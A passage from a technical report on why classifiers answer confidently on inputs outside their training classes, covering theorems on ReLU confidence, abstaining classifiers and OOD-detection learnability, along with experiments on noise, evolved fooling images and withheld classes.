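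If any duplicate training pictures have the same label, the table labels every training picture correctly, because it stores each one with its label. The nearest-neighbour rule does too, because the closest stored picture is the picture itself or an identical copy. On photographs of airplanes, the table always abstains because it contains none, while the nearest-neighbour rule always returns "cat" or "dog". Both classifiers therefore have a training accuracy of 100%, but on new-class inputs the table has a hallucination rate of 0% and the nearest-neighbour rule has a rate of 100%.

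The table has a perfect record but low coverage. Two photographs almost never match in every pixel, so it also abstains on nearly every new photograph of a cat or a dog. Storing answers works better when inputs repeat. With only 1,000 equally likely in-distribution inputs, a table built from 1,000 random examples covers about 63% of new inputs, and one built from 5,000 covers about 99%.

An engineer can also get rates between 0% and 100% by giving the nearest-neighbour rule a distance limit, so that it abstains if the closest stored picture is beyond the limit. The table below uses invented numbers.

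| Distance limit | Training accuracy | Coverage | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the lookup table) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| 20 | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| None (the nearest-neighbour rule) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training accuracy is 100% in every row because a training picture is always at distance zero from itself.

Held-out accuracy doesn't bound the hallucination rate either, because two networks can give the same answer for every image of a cat or dog but different answers for airplanes. High accuracy could still correlate with a low hallucination rate in practice.

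### Why confidence can grow with distance

For the nearest-neighbour rule, a large distance is a reason to abstain. The softmax confidence of a neural network can do the reverse and increase with distance from the training data. Logistic regression, a classifier with two labels and no hidden layers, is the simplest example. With a single number $x$ as input, a weight $w$ and no constant term, the probability of "dog" is

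$$p(\text{dog} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

which is what softmax gives for two logits that differ by $wx$.

Say the training set is one cat at $x=-1$ and one dog at $x=1$, and training stops at a weight of 4.

| Input $x$ | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 (the training dog) | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.999999998 |

Every step of 1 to the right multiplies the odds in favour of "dog" by $e^4$, or about 55. No training example lies beyond 1, yet the classifier is far more confident at 5 than on the dog it was trained on. A confidence threshold can't fix this, because any threshold low enough to accept the training dog also accepts everything to its right. A threshold of 0.99 rejects both training examples but accepts the input at 5.

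Further training makes the problem worse, because every increase in the weight raises the classifier's confidence at 5. The cross-entropy loss on each training example is $\ln(1+e^{-w})$, which is about 0.018 at a weight of 4 and keeps falling as the weight grows. Training therefore keeps increasing the weight, even though the classifier has had perfect training accuracy since the weight became positive.

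Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that something similar happens in neural networks built from ReLUs, hidden units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The theorem also covers such networks when they include the convolutional and residual layers common in image classifiers.

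A tiny network with one input shows how the proof works. It has two hidden units, $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, x-3)$. The logit for "cat" is always 0, and the logit for "dog" is $a - 3b$.

| Range of $x$ | Active units | Logit for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | $a$ | $x$ |
| Above 3 | $a$ and $b$ | $9 - 2x$ |

Within each range the same units are active, so the logit follows a straight line. In a network with many inputs, the ranges become regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns of active and inactive units, so the number of regions is finite.

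Next, take any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The points $\alpha x$ form a ray that starts at the origin and passes through $x$. The regions are convex, so if two points on the ray are in the same region, everything between them is too. The ray therefore can't return to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one of them.

In that last region, the logit for label $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ no longer change. Each logit therefore grows or falls at a constant rate $v_k^\top x$ as $\alpha$ increases. Let $k^*$ be the label with the highest rate. Its probability is

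$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \ne k^*} e^{-\alpha\,(v_{k^*} - v_k)^\top x \;+\; a_k - a_{k^*}}}$$

For every other label $k$, $(v_{k^*} - v_k)^\top x$ is positive, so every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the probability of $k^*$ tends to 1.

In the small network, the probability of "dog" is 0.953 at $x=3$ and falls to 0.5 at $x=4.5$, so the network at first becomes less confident as the input moves away. Beyond that point "cat" is more probable by a growing margin, and its probability reaches 0.99998 at $x=10$. The theorem describes only what happens eventually. It does not determine which label ends up most probable, or the point on the ray after which the confidence only rises.

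The theorem requires that no two labels have the same vector $v_k$ in any region. The small network breaks this condition to the left of zero, where neither hidden unit is active. Both logits are 0 there, and the network returns 0.5 for each label no matter how far away the input is. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak for a normally trained network, although they know of no way to enforce it during training. Even when the condition holds, two labels can tie for the highest rate in a few directions, so the theorem covers "almost any" input rather than every input.

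Dividing every logit by a constant, a common way to make a network less confident, doesn't change the conclusion, because the logits still move apart at constant rates, only more slowly. Training the same network to be unsure on noise can move the problem further from the training data, but the theorem still applies to the trained network.

The more serious limitation is that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Multiplying a photograph's pixel values by a million doesn't produce a valid photograph, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also doesn't specifically cover airplanes, since a picture of an airplane isn't a scaled-up picture of a dog and may be no further from the training data than a picture of an unusual cat. For images, the theorem is a warning about the network's design, and experiments have to show whether the problem appears within the valid pixel range.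 Hein and colleagues found high confidence on noise images, including some whose pixel values they had scaled up and then clipped to that range.

Not all networks have this problem. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so all the logits are nearly equal and each of the $K$ labels gets a probability of about $1/K$. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training example. If the absolute differences between any two labels' weights add up to at most $A$, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

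$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\epsilon)}\right)$$

With two labels, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 10$, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 at a distance of 2.5 or more. A confidence threshold would then reject distant inputs, as the distance limit did for the nearest-neighbour rule. The threshold would still accept an airplane picture close to a training picture.

### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

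The proofs so far have been about failures, but a classifier that is allowed to abstain can also come with a guarantee. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, studied programs that answer a yes-or-no question with "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". Their example is whether a person counts as someone's dependent for tax purposes, given facts such as age and income. They called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces never gives a wrong "Yes" or "No" on any input. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would meet this definition, so they also required the program to be useful, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$ it outputs "I don't know" on less than a share $\epsilon$ of inputs from the training distribution.

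A classifier is reliable if its hallucination rate is 0% on shifted inputs from any source, and useful if its coverage is high. The lookup table is reliable but usually not useful.

In Rivest and Sloan's method, a teacher breaks the tax rule into simple parts and gives labeled examples of each. For each part, the algorithm keeps every formula that fits the examples, and the final program answers only when the remaining formulas agree. The correct formula always fits, so it is always among those kept, and any answer they all agree on must be correct. The formulas may disagree on a rare case, such as an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents and grandparents are dead, and the program then abstains.

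The same idea works for a rule with one number. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" whenever $x$ is at least some unknown cutoff, and the training set has a "no" at 2.9 and a "yes" at 3.1. The cutoff must be between them. The program can answer "yes" at 1,000,000 with certainty, even though it has no example nearby, and needs to abstain only between 2.9 and 3.1. Being far from the training data is therefore not in itself a reason to abstain. But the certainty comes entirely from the assumption that the rule is a cutoff. If the true rule were "yes from 3 to 10", the same program would be wrong at 1,000,000.

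The guarantee also assumes that each input has a right answer. "Cat or dog?" has no right answer for an airplane, but "is this a dog?" does, which is one reason to train a separate yes-or-no output for each label. For the guarantee to hold, the list of candidate rules must then include one that gives the right answer for airplanes too.

Kivinen showed in 1990 that learning even rectangles under this definition, which allows no errors, takes an exponential number of examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) cite this result in *Beyond Perturbations* and therefore allow a few errors. They also give the algorithm a sample of the unfamiliar inputs without their labels, which Rivest and Sloan's algorithm did not have. A hospital, for example, might have old lung scans with diagnoses and a batch of new scans that no doctor has examined.

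Let $P$ be the source of the training data and $Q$ any other source. Goldwasser and colleagues try to keep the sum of two probabilities small. The first is the probability that the classifier answers an input from $Q$ incorrectly, which is the hallucination rate $H_S$ on shifted inputs. The second is the probability that it abstains on an input from $P$, which is one minus the coverage.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ that fits all the labeled examples. It then searches the permitted classifiers for one that agrees with $h$ on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabeled inputs. Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree, because the training examples don't determine which is right. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the unlabeled inputs, not counting those where it already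 abstains.

This works because the correct rule is itself one of the permitted classifiers and agrees with $h$ on every training example. If $h$ were still wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the unlabeled inputs, the correct rule would be one of the classifiers Rejectron was searching for, and the search would have continued. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, and it runs for fewer than $1/\epsilon$ rounds because each round rejects more than a share $\epsilon$ of the unlabeled inputs. The small number of rounds keeps the final rule simple enough that it will rarely abstain on new inputs from $P$.

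With $n$ labeled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabeled ones from $Q$, the theorem guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$H_S \le 2\epsilon^* \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - C \le \epsilon^*, \qquad \epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted classifiers are. It is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. For classifiers that answer "yes" inside one interval of the number line and "no" outside it, $d$ is 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points they can't answer "yes" to the outer two and "no" to the middle one.

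For these intervals, the formula gives the following guarantees at 95% probability:

| Labeled examples, and as many unlabeled | Hallucination rate at most | Coverage at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1% | 98.5% |

The guarantee requires a lot of data. For a family of classifiers with a VC dimension of a million, $\epsilon^*$ drops below 100% only after about 160 million labeled examples, so the theorem gives no practical assurance about large neural networks. A better proof could improve these numbers by only a limited amount, since Goldwasser and colleagues show that for some families, every algorithm's errors and abstentions add up to at least a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. When the training and test inputs come from the same source, the corresponding error is only about $d/n$.

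The guarantee depends on the unlabeled inputs, as the interval example shows. Suppose every training example is a "no". The "yes" interval could then be in any gap between examples, and the unfamiliar inputs could all fall in the same gap as that interval. Without seeing them, the classifier would have to abstain in every gap to be safe, and so on nearly every new input from $P$. With a sample from $Q$, it only has to abstain in gaps that contain many unlabeled inputs and can answer "no" in the rest. It makes few errors because only one gap can contain the "yes" interval, and it answers "no" there only if that gap contains few unlabeled inputs.

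Rejectron may still abstain on almost everything from $Q$, because the guarantee limits abstention only on $P$. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using their method where the training data leaves out a group of people, as in commercial systems that guess gender from faces and often misclassify people with darker skin. Abstaining mostly on one group can also do harm, and the overall coverage would not show the imbalance.

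The theorem also assumes that the correct labels don't change between training and use, and that some permitted classifier labels every input correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best permitted classifier is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. If $\eta$ is 1%, that is on the order of 10%.

### When detection cannot be learned

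Most methods for detecting OOD inputs get no sample of them in advance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm trained only on in-distribution examples can learn both to classify in-distribution inputs and to reject inputs from new classes. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best available classifier as the training set grows. It must do so at a known rate, for every combination of in-distribution and OOD sources under consideration and any share $\pi$ of OOD inputs in the stream.

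When the two sources overlap, the best classifier can depend on the unknown share. Suppose 10% of the dog snapshots on the pet website look exactly like 10% of the photographs in a collection of wolves, and "wolf" is not one of the labels. If a wrong rejection and a hallucinated answer are equally bad, the best classifier answers these pictures when the stream contains more dogs than wolves and abstains when it contains fewer. The training set contains no wolves and no information about their share, so no algorithm can get this right in both cases, however large the training set is.

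Fang and colleagues state the requirement as an equation. Let $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ be the average cost of classifier $h$ on in-distribution inputs and $R^{\text{out}}(h)$ its average cost on OOD inputs. For a single pair of sources and an unknown share, the task is learnable exactly when

$$\inf_{h}\big[(1-\pi)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi R^{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\pi)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}(h) + \pi \inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

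for every share $\pi$ below 1, where "inf" is the lowest cost that the permitted classifiers can reach or approach. On the right-hand side, one classifier may be best for cats and dogs and a different one best for wolves. The equation holds only if a single classifier can be as good as both, or arbitrarily close to it. With the overlapping pictures it fails, because answering them costs something on the wolves and rejecting them costs something on the dogs.

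A detector meant to work everywhere must also handle overlapping sources, so Fang and colleagues conclude that the task is not learnable over all possible sources, except in trivial cases where what the classifier rejects is fixed in advance. They prove similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on $\pi$. The difficulty there is that one ranking of the inputs would have to be the best possible against several OOD sources at once.

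Overlap also sets a minimum for the hallucination rate, which follows from a lemma in *Beyond Perturbations*. The total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of inputs. The inputs a classifier answers are one such set, with probability $C$ under $P$ and $H$ under $Q$. Therefore

$$H \ge C - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance from the dogs and cats to the wolves is 0.9, any classifier with 95% coverage hallucinates on at least 5% of the wolves, whatever its threshold, network or training method. If the sources don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the bound doesn't rule out a hallucination rate of zero.

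Even without overlap, the task can be impossible if the permitted classifiers aren't flexible enough. Suppose the in-distribution inputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 2 and 3, and the OOD inputs lie between 1 and 2. A detector that accepts a single interval can't accept all the in-distribution inputs without also accepting the OOD ones. Allowing two intervals would solve this case, but not one where the in-distribution inputs form three groups. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible. But Fang and colleagues prove that any family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension fails at OOD detection in some case without overlap, as long as each input is rejected by at least one member of the family and some members accept infinitely many inputs.

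For families built from fully connected neural networks, they find that the task is learnable for all non-overlapping sources if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. The result therefore gives little assurance about training sets of any practical size.

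These theorems concern an algorithm that must work for every combination of sources in a huge collection, most of which no engineer will ever encounter, so they limit real detectors less than the word "impossible" suggests. Fang and colleagues also prove positive results for smaller collections. With a finite number of in-distribution sources, for example, the task is learnable exactly when, for each source, a single permitted classifier can be close to the best both on that source and on all the OOD sources that may accompany it. They consider this condition realistic when the OOD images differ clearly from the training images in both subject and style. They advise designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work universally.

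Some of the pessimism also comes from requiring the same learning rate in every case. In learning theory, a problem is uniformly learnable if one number of examples is enough for every case, and non-uniformly learnable if the number can depend on the case. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, and gives algorithms for the cases where learning is possible. An engineer who relied on a non-uniform guarantee might not know in advance whether the training set was large enough.

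### A theorem about language models

A well-known theorem connects hallucination with classification, but it is about a different problem from the one in this report. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) study the errors a language model makes after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to imitate a large collection of text. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors, and compare the language model with a classifier that decides whether a text is valid.

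They build this classifier from the language model itself. It labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The test texts are an equal mixture of valid texts from the training distribution and errors picked at random. If $\text{err}$ is the probability that the language model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test texts that the "is it valid" classifier mislabels, then

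$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

In this formula, $\delta$ measures the model's miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cutoff and their true total probability. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining.

The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When it accepts an error, the language model assigned that error a probability above the cutoff of $1/|E|$, so the share of errors it accepts can't exceed the probability that the model generates one of them. When it rejects a valid text, the model assigned that text too little probability. Apart from the miscalibration $\delta$, the model must have put the missing probability on other texts below the cutoff. At most $|V|/|E|$ of it can be on valid texts, so the rest must be on errors. The factor of 2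 arises because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test.

Birthdays are a good example, because you can't infer the date from a person's name. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.003. If the classifier mislabels 40% of the test statements about birthdays and $\delta$ is 0.02, the language model generates a false birthday at least about 78% of the time. The paper also shows that if 20% of birthday facts occur only once in the training text, a model is expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after pretraining.

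A language model can be free of errors without contradicting the theorem. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of a model that always outputs "I don't know" and a model that only repeats text from an error-free training set. The first is like a classifier that never answers, and the second is like the lookup table. Both avoid errors by failing to learn the distribution of the text.

Kalai and colleagues also give a reason why later training may not remove the errors, and this one applies to classifiers too. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can never lower the score. The penalty $w_m$ for a wrong answer then equals the penalty $w_r$ for a withheld one, and Chow's formula gives a best threshold of zero. An engineer who chooses an image classifier by its held-out accuracy, and counts abstentions as failures, will likewise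 favour one that always answers.

The inequality itself, however, covers only mistakes on in-distribution inputs, because the "is it valid" problem uses the same equal mixture of valid texts and random errors for training and testing. Every text also has a right label. An image classifier in the same position would have "anything else" as one of its labels, with training examples from the same source as the airplanes in the test. Its mistakes would be ordinary misclassifications, like calling a cat a dog.

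## Controlled experiments: noise, artificial images and withheld classes

Hein and colleagues' theorem describes inputs far outside the valid range of pixel values. To learn how a trained network responds within that range, researchers test it on inputs that belong to none of its classes and count the answers it gives. They may generate random noise, search for patterns that the network classifies with high confidence, or leave a class out of training and test the network on it.

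### Random noise

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generated 10,000 noise images of 784 pixels each, drawing every pixel independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They gave these images to classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. They also gave 1,000 colour noise images to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They mainly used maxout networks, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions.

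| Classifier | Trained on | Noise images answered | Average confidence in those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax | Digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with a separate yes-or-no output per digit | Digits | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax regression (no hidden layers) | Digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network | Digits | 0% | None |
| Convolutional maxout network with softmax | Photographs | 93.4% | 84.4% |

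The third column is the hallucination rate on noise at a threshold of 0.5. The network still answered 68% of the noise images when it had separate yes-or-no outputs, so the requirement that probabilities sum to one explains only part of the problem. A classifier with no hidden layers answered more than half of the images, so depth doesn't fully explain it either.

The RBF network's rate of zero is consistent with the proof that its confidence fades with distance, but Goodfellow and colleagues do not report its coverage. In another test in the same paper, a shallow RBF network had an average confidence of only 60.6% on ordinary digits, so a threshold of 0.5 would probably withhold many correct answers. When they tried to train deeper RBF networks, the ones that resisted misleading inputs had high error on the training set.

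The noise was also more extreme than any real image. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale that the paper uses for digits, about two thirds of the random values are below 0 or above 1. A typical noise image is about as far from an all-black image as an all-white one is, which is the greatest distance possible for a valid image. The experiment is therefore closer to the conditions of the theorem than to those of a cheque reader with a dirty lens.

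The networks gave some labels far more often than others. Of the maxout network's wrong answers on digits, 45.3% were "5" and none were "8". The photograph network called about half of its noise images frogs and none airplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to get a particular label by moving a noise image one step in the direction that raised that label's probability. This worked every time for frogs and trucks and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class.

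They also trained a maxout network on noise, which reduced its rate on random noise to zero without making it worse at reading digits. The network still gave confident answers to noise images that had been moved one such step. Like the "anything else" label, the training worked for inputs close to its examples but failed for others that a person could hardly tell apart from them.

Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a similar test and drew a more hopeful conclusion. Their digit network had an average confidence of 91% on Gaussian noise, almost the same as Goodfellow's figure. But its AUROC was 90%, because its confidence on real digits was usually even higher. On noise with uniformly distributed pixel values, the average confidence was 83% and the AUROC 99%. An engineer could reject most of this noise by setting a high confidence threshold, though a threshold of 0.5 would let nearly all of it through.

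Noise was sometimes harder to reject than photographs. A network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 77% on Gaussian noise but only 56% on photographs of unfamiliar scenes. Its AUROC was 88% for the noise and 91% for the photographs.

### Searching for images that get high confidence

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for the images that a network would classify most confidently. Their program started from random images and altered one at random in each round. If the network gave the altered image a higher probability for any class than the best image so far, the program kept it for that class. One version of the program changed individual pixels, and the other evolved a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

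The experiments used two networks whose accuracy on held-out data was typical for their time. LeNet, trained on MNIST, labeled 99.06% of new digits correctly. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, labeled 57.4% of new photographs correctly.

| Network | How the program built the images | Rounds of evolution | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Pixel by pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
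| LeNet | From a formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Pixel by pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | From a formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

The more accurate network was easier to fool, but this is weak evidence about the effect of accuracy, because the two networks also differ in the number of labels and the amount of training data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either could matter. With many similar classes, for instance, an image that scores high for one breed of dog will probably also get some probability for other breeds, which limits the network's confidence in any one of them.

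The program keeps an image because the network is confident on it, so the median measures how well the search worked. These percentages are therefore not hallucination rates in the sense used for noise. The median is relevant to someone who expects an attacker, such as the operator of a face-recognition camera, and much less relevant to someone who expects random junk.

It is also a little less certain that no label fits these images. Nguyen and colleagues describe them as unrecognisable, but many contain some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball", and a few resemble the object once the viewer knows the label. According to Nguyen and colleagues, such a feature is enough to distinguish the class from the others, so an image with the stitching can get high confidence without having the shape of a ball.

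Some of the images fooled more than one network. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, although the two networks have different designs. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would match 0.1% of the time. When the search used the average of three networks' probabilities, it still found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 rounds.

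Nguyen and colleagues then retrained both networks with an extra class for the evolved images. For AlexNet, the median confidence in images from a new search fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. For LeNet, 15 rounds of searching and retraining made no difference, even though evolved images made up a quarter of the training set by the end. The researchers suspect that a network can tell such patterns from photographs more easily than from digits.

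Newer designs were vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise the probability of a chosen class. Wide residual networks, then among the best on CIFAR-10, labeled the resulting noise as ordinary objects with confidences such as 99.99%. The paper did the same to three networks that classify digits, including two that had been trained to withstand deliberately altered images. Some of the noise generated for one of those two had begun to look like a 3, a 4 or a 7.

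### Leaving a class out of training

Withheld classes are a fairer test of everyday use, because the inputs are real. Hendrycks and Gimpel removed some subjects from three collections of text, trained a classifier on the rest, and tested whether its confidence was lower on the removed subjects.

| Collection | Subjects used in training | Subjects withheld | Held-out accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
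| 20 Newsgroups | 15 | 5 | 92.7% | 75% |
| Reuters 8 | 6 | 2 | 97.5% | 92% |
| Reuters 52 | 40 | 12 | 92.5% | 95% |

The first and last classifiers have nearly the same held-out accuracy, but on the withheld subjects one has an AUROC of 75% and the other 95%. The texts and the classifiers differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that held-out accuracy doesn't determine the AUROC.

Li and colleagues chose a class that their network was likely to confuse with one it knew. They trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, reached a held-out accuracy of 95%, and then gave it dogs. They tried to detect the dogs with the Mahalanobis distance, a score based on the feature vector that enters the network's last layer. If $e(x)$ is the feature vector of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the features, the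 score is

$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to distance in directions where the training features vary little. An input far from every class average gets a low score.

The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. When Li and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by relying on fur, legs or ears, and dogs have all of these.

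Li and colleagues trained a simpler network, LeNet-5, on only cars and trucks. It confidently labeled dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidences as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have removed those dogs without also removing the trucks.

### Can a better score fix it?

A poor AUROC could mean that the score is bad or that the features don't contain the information. To find out which, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet-trained networks to separate ImageNet photographs from OOD ones. Unlike a real detector, this classifier was trained on labeled examples of both, yet it could not fully separate them on the harder OOD collections. Even with features from a much larger network, a ViT-G/14 pretrained on internet-scale data, the error was above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes missing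 from ImageNet's list.

The test rules out only linear separation, so Li and colleagues go too far when they call this remaining error "irreducible" and conclude that no feature-based method can get below it. In the earlier example where the OOD inputs lie between two groups of in-distribution inputs, a linear classifier does no better than chance, but a rule with two cutoffs separates them perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance isn't linear either, so in principle it could beat the linear classifier.

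They also found that much of the error came from features that didn't help detect OOD images. When they used knowledge of the OOD images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others, so an engineer can't make this choice without knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

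Their main argument is that a classifier's probabilities describe only uncertainty about which of the known labels is right, whereas an OOD detector needs the probability that the input came from somewhere else. If $p(x)$ is the density of inputs like $x$ in the training source, $q(x)$ their density in the OOD source, and $\pi$ the share of inputs that are OOD, that probability is

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

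This formula doesn't use the labels. A network gives similar probabilities to two labels for a photo of a cat and a dog on the same sofa, even though the photo is in-distribution, since pet owners upload such pictures. Conversely, a dog that looks like a truck gets a confident label although it is OOD.

Both cases occur in practice. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes, and networks are much less confident on them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the confidence-based scores had an AUROC of about 0.6. For the other case, they tested photographs of striped textures, which have no ImageNet label, and every confidence-based score performed about as well as chance.

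Larger networks do better, but not by enough to solve the problem. With the largest softmax probability as the score, the FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 83.2% for a ResNet-18 and 56.2% for the ViT-G/14. On a broader collection of textures, the figures were 71.0% and 48.0%. The average over 14 networks and three OOD collections was 66.5%, so at 95% coverage the networks answered about two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

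In one of their tests with text, a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither had an FPR95 of 95.6% on SNLI, a collection built from image captions. This result is less alarming than it looks because SNLI uses the same three labels. Its inputs are shifted rather than new-class, so an accepted input is a hallucination only if the model labels it wrongly.

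Confidence can still be useful because it can correlate with whether an input is out-of-distribution, even though it measures something else. Hendrycks and Gimpel's Reuters tests are an example. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such methods sometimes get reasonable results on benchmarks. Their experiment also reports only one withheld class, dogs, chosen for their likeness to cats. Withholding frogs instead might have given a quite different number.

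### Three proposed remedies

One remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the network's parameters. Many parameter settings may fit the training data, and if they disagree about an input, the network should abstain. Li and colleagues object that with unlimited training data only one setting would remain, so there would be no disagreement even though out-of-distribution inputs would still occur. They tested this by computing the uncertainty of the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. However, they kept the features fixed, and in practice more data could also improve the features.

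Another approach is to model the density $p(x)$ and reject inputs where it is low. Li and colleagues use a small example to show how an accurate model can be the worse detector. In-distribution inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that has learned the in-distribution density perfectly gives the highest scores to inputs near 0, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A model that wrongly puts the mean far to the left gives higher scores to smaller numbers, and its AUROC is about 0.921, the best possible here. The accurate model gives low scores to inputs such as −3 because they are rare in training, even though the OOD source produces them about 3,000 times less often.

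A third method, outlier exposure, trains the network on a collection of OOD images to give every label equal probability. In Li and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10, this improved detection for most new-class collections, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the images used in the extra training. It also reduced accuracy on shifted inputs by over 10%, because the network had learned to give low-confidence answers to unusual images in general, including those it could otherwise have labeled correctly.

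### Following one network through training

A single network can also be tested repeatedly as it trains, which removes differences in design and data from the comparison. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured its FPR95 on three OOD collections at successive epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. They used the energy score, which despite its name is just the logarithm of the softmax denominator:

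$$s(x) = \ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

This score keeps the information that softmax discards. In the earlier example, the dog photograph and the airplane both got a confidence of 0.953, but their energy scores are about 4.05 and −5.95.

FPR95 improved until about epoch 60, when the training loss was already small. It then got worse on the OOD collections, even though the loss on both the training and the held-out images kept falling. This was not ordinary overfitting, which would have worsened performance on new in-distribution images.

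Zhu and colleagues found that after epoch 60 the network became more confident on both in-distribution and OOD images, and that their scores overlapped more. Growing logits can't fully explain this, because FPR95 depends only on the order of the scores, and multiplying every logit by the same number would leave that order almost unchanged when one logit dominates. Some OOD images must also have moved up in the ranking relative to in-distribution ones.

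They attribute this to memorisation. By epoch 60 the network had learned the typical pictures of each class, and most of the pictures it had yet to learn were atypical, such as those showing an object in an odd pose or setting. To fit these, the network has to accept more kinds of features as evidence for a class, and some OOD images have those features too.

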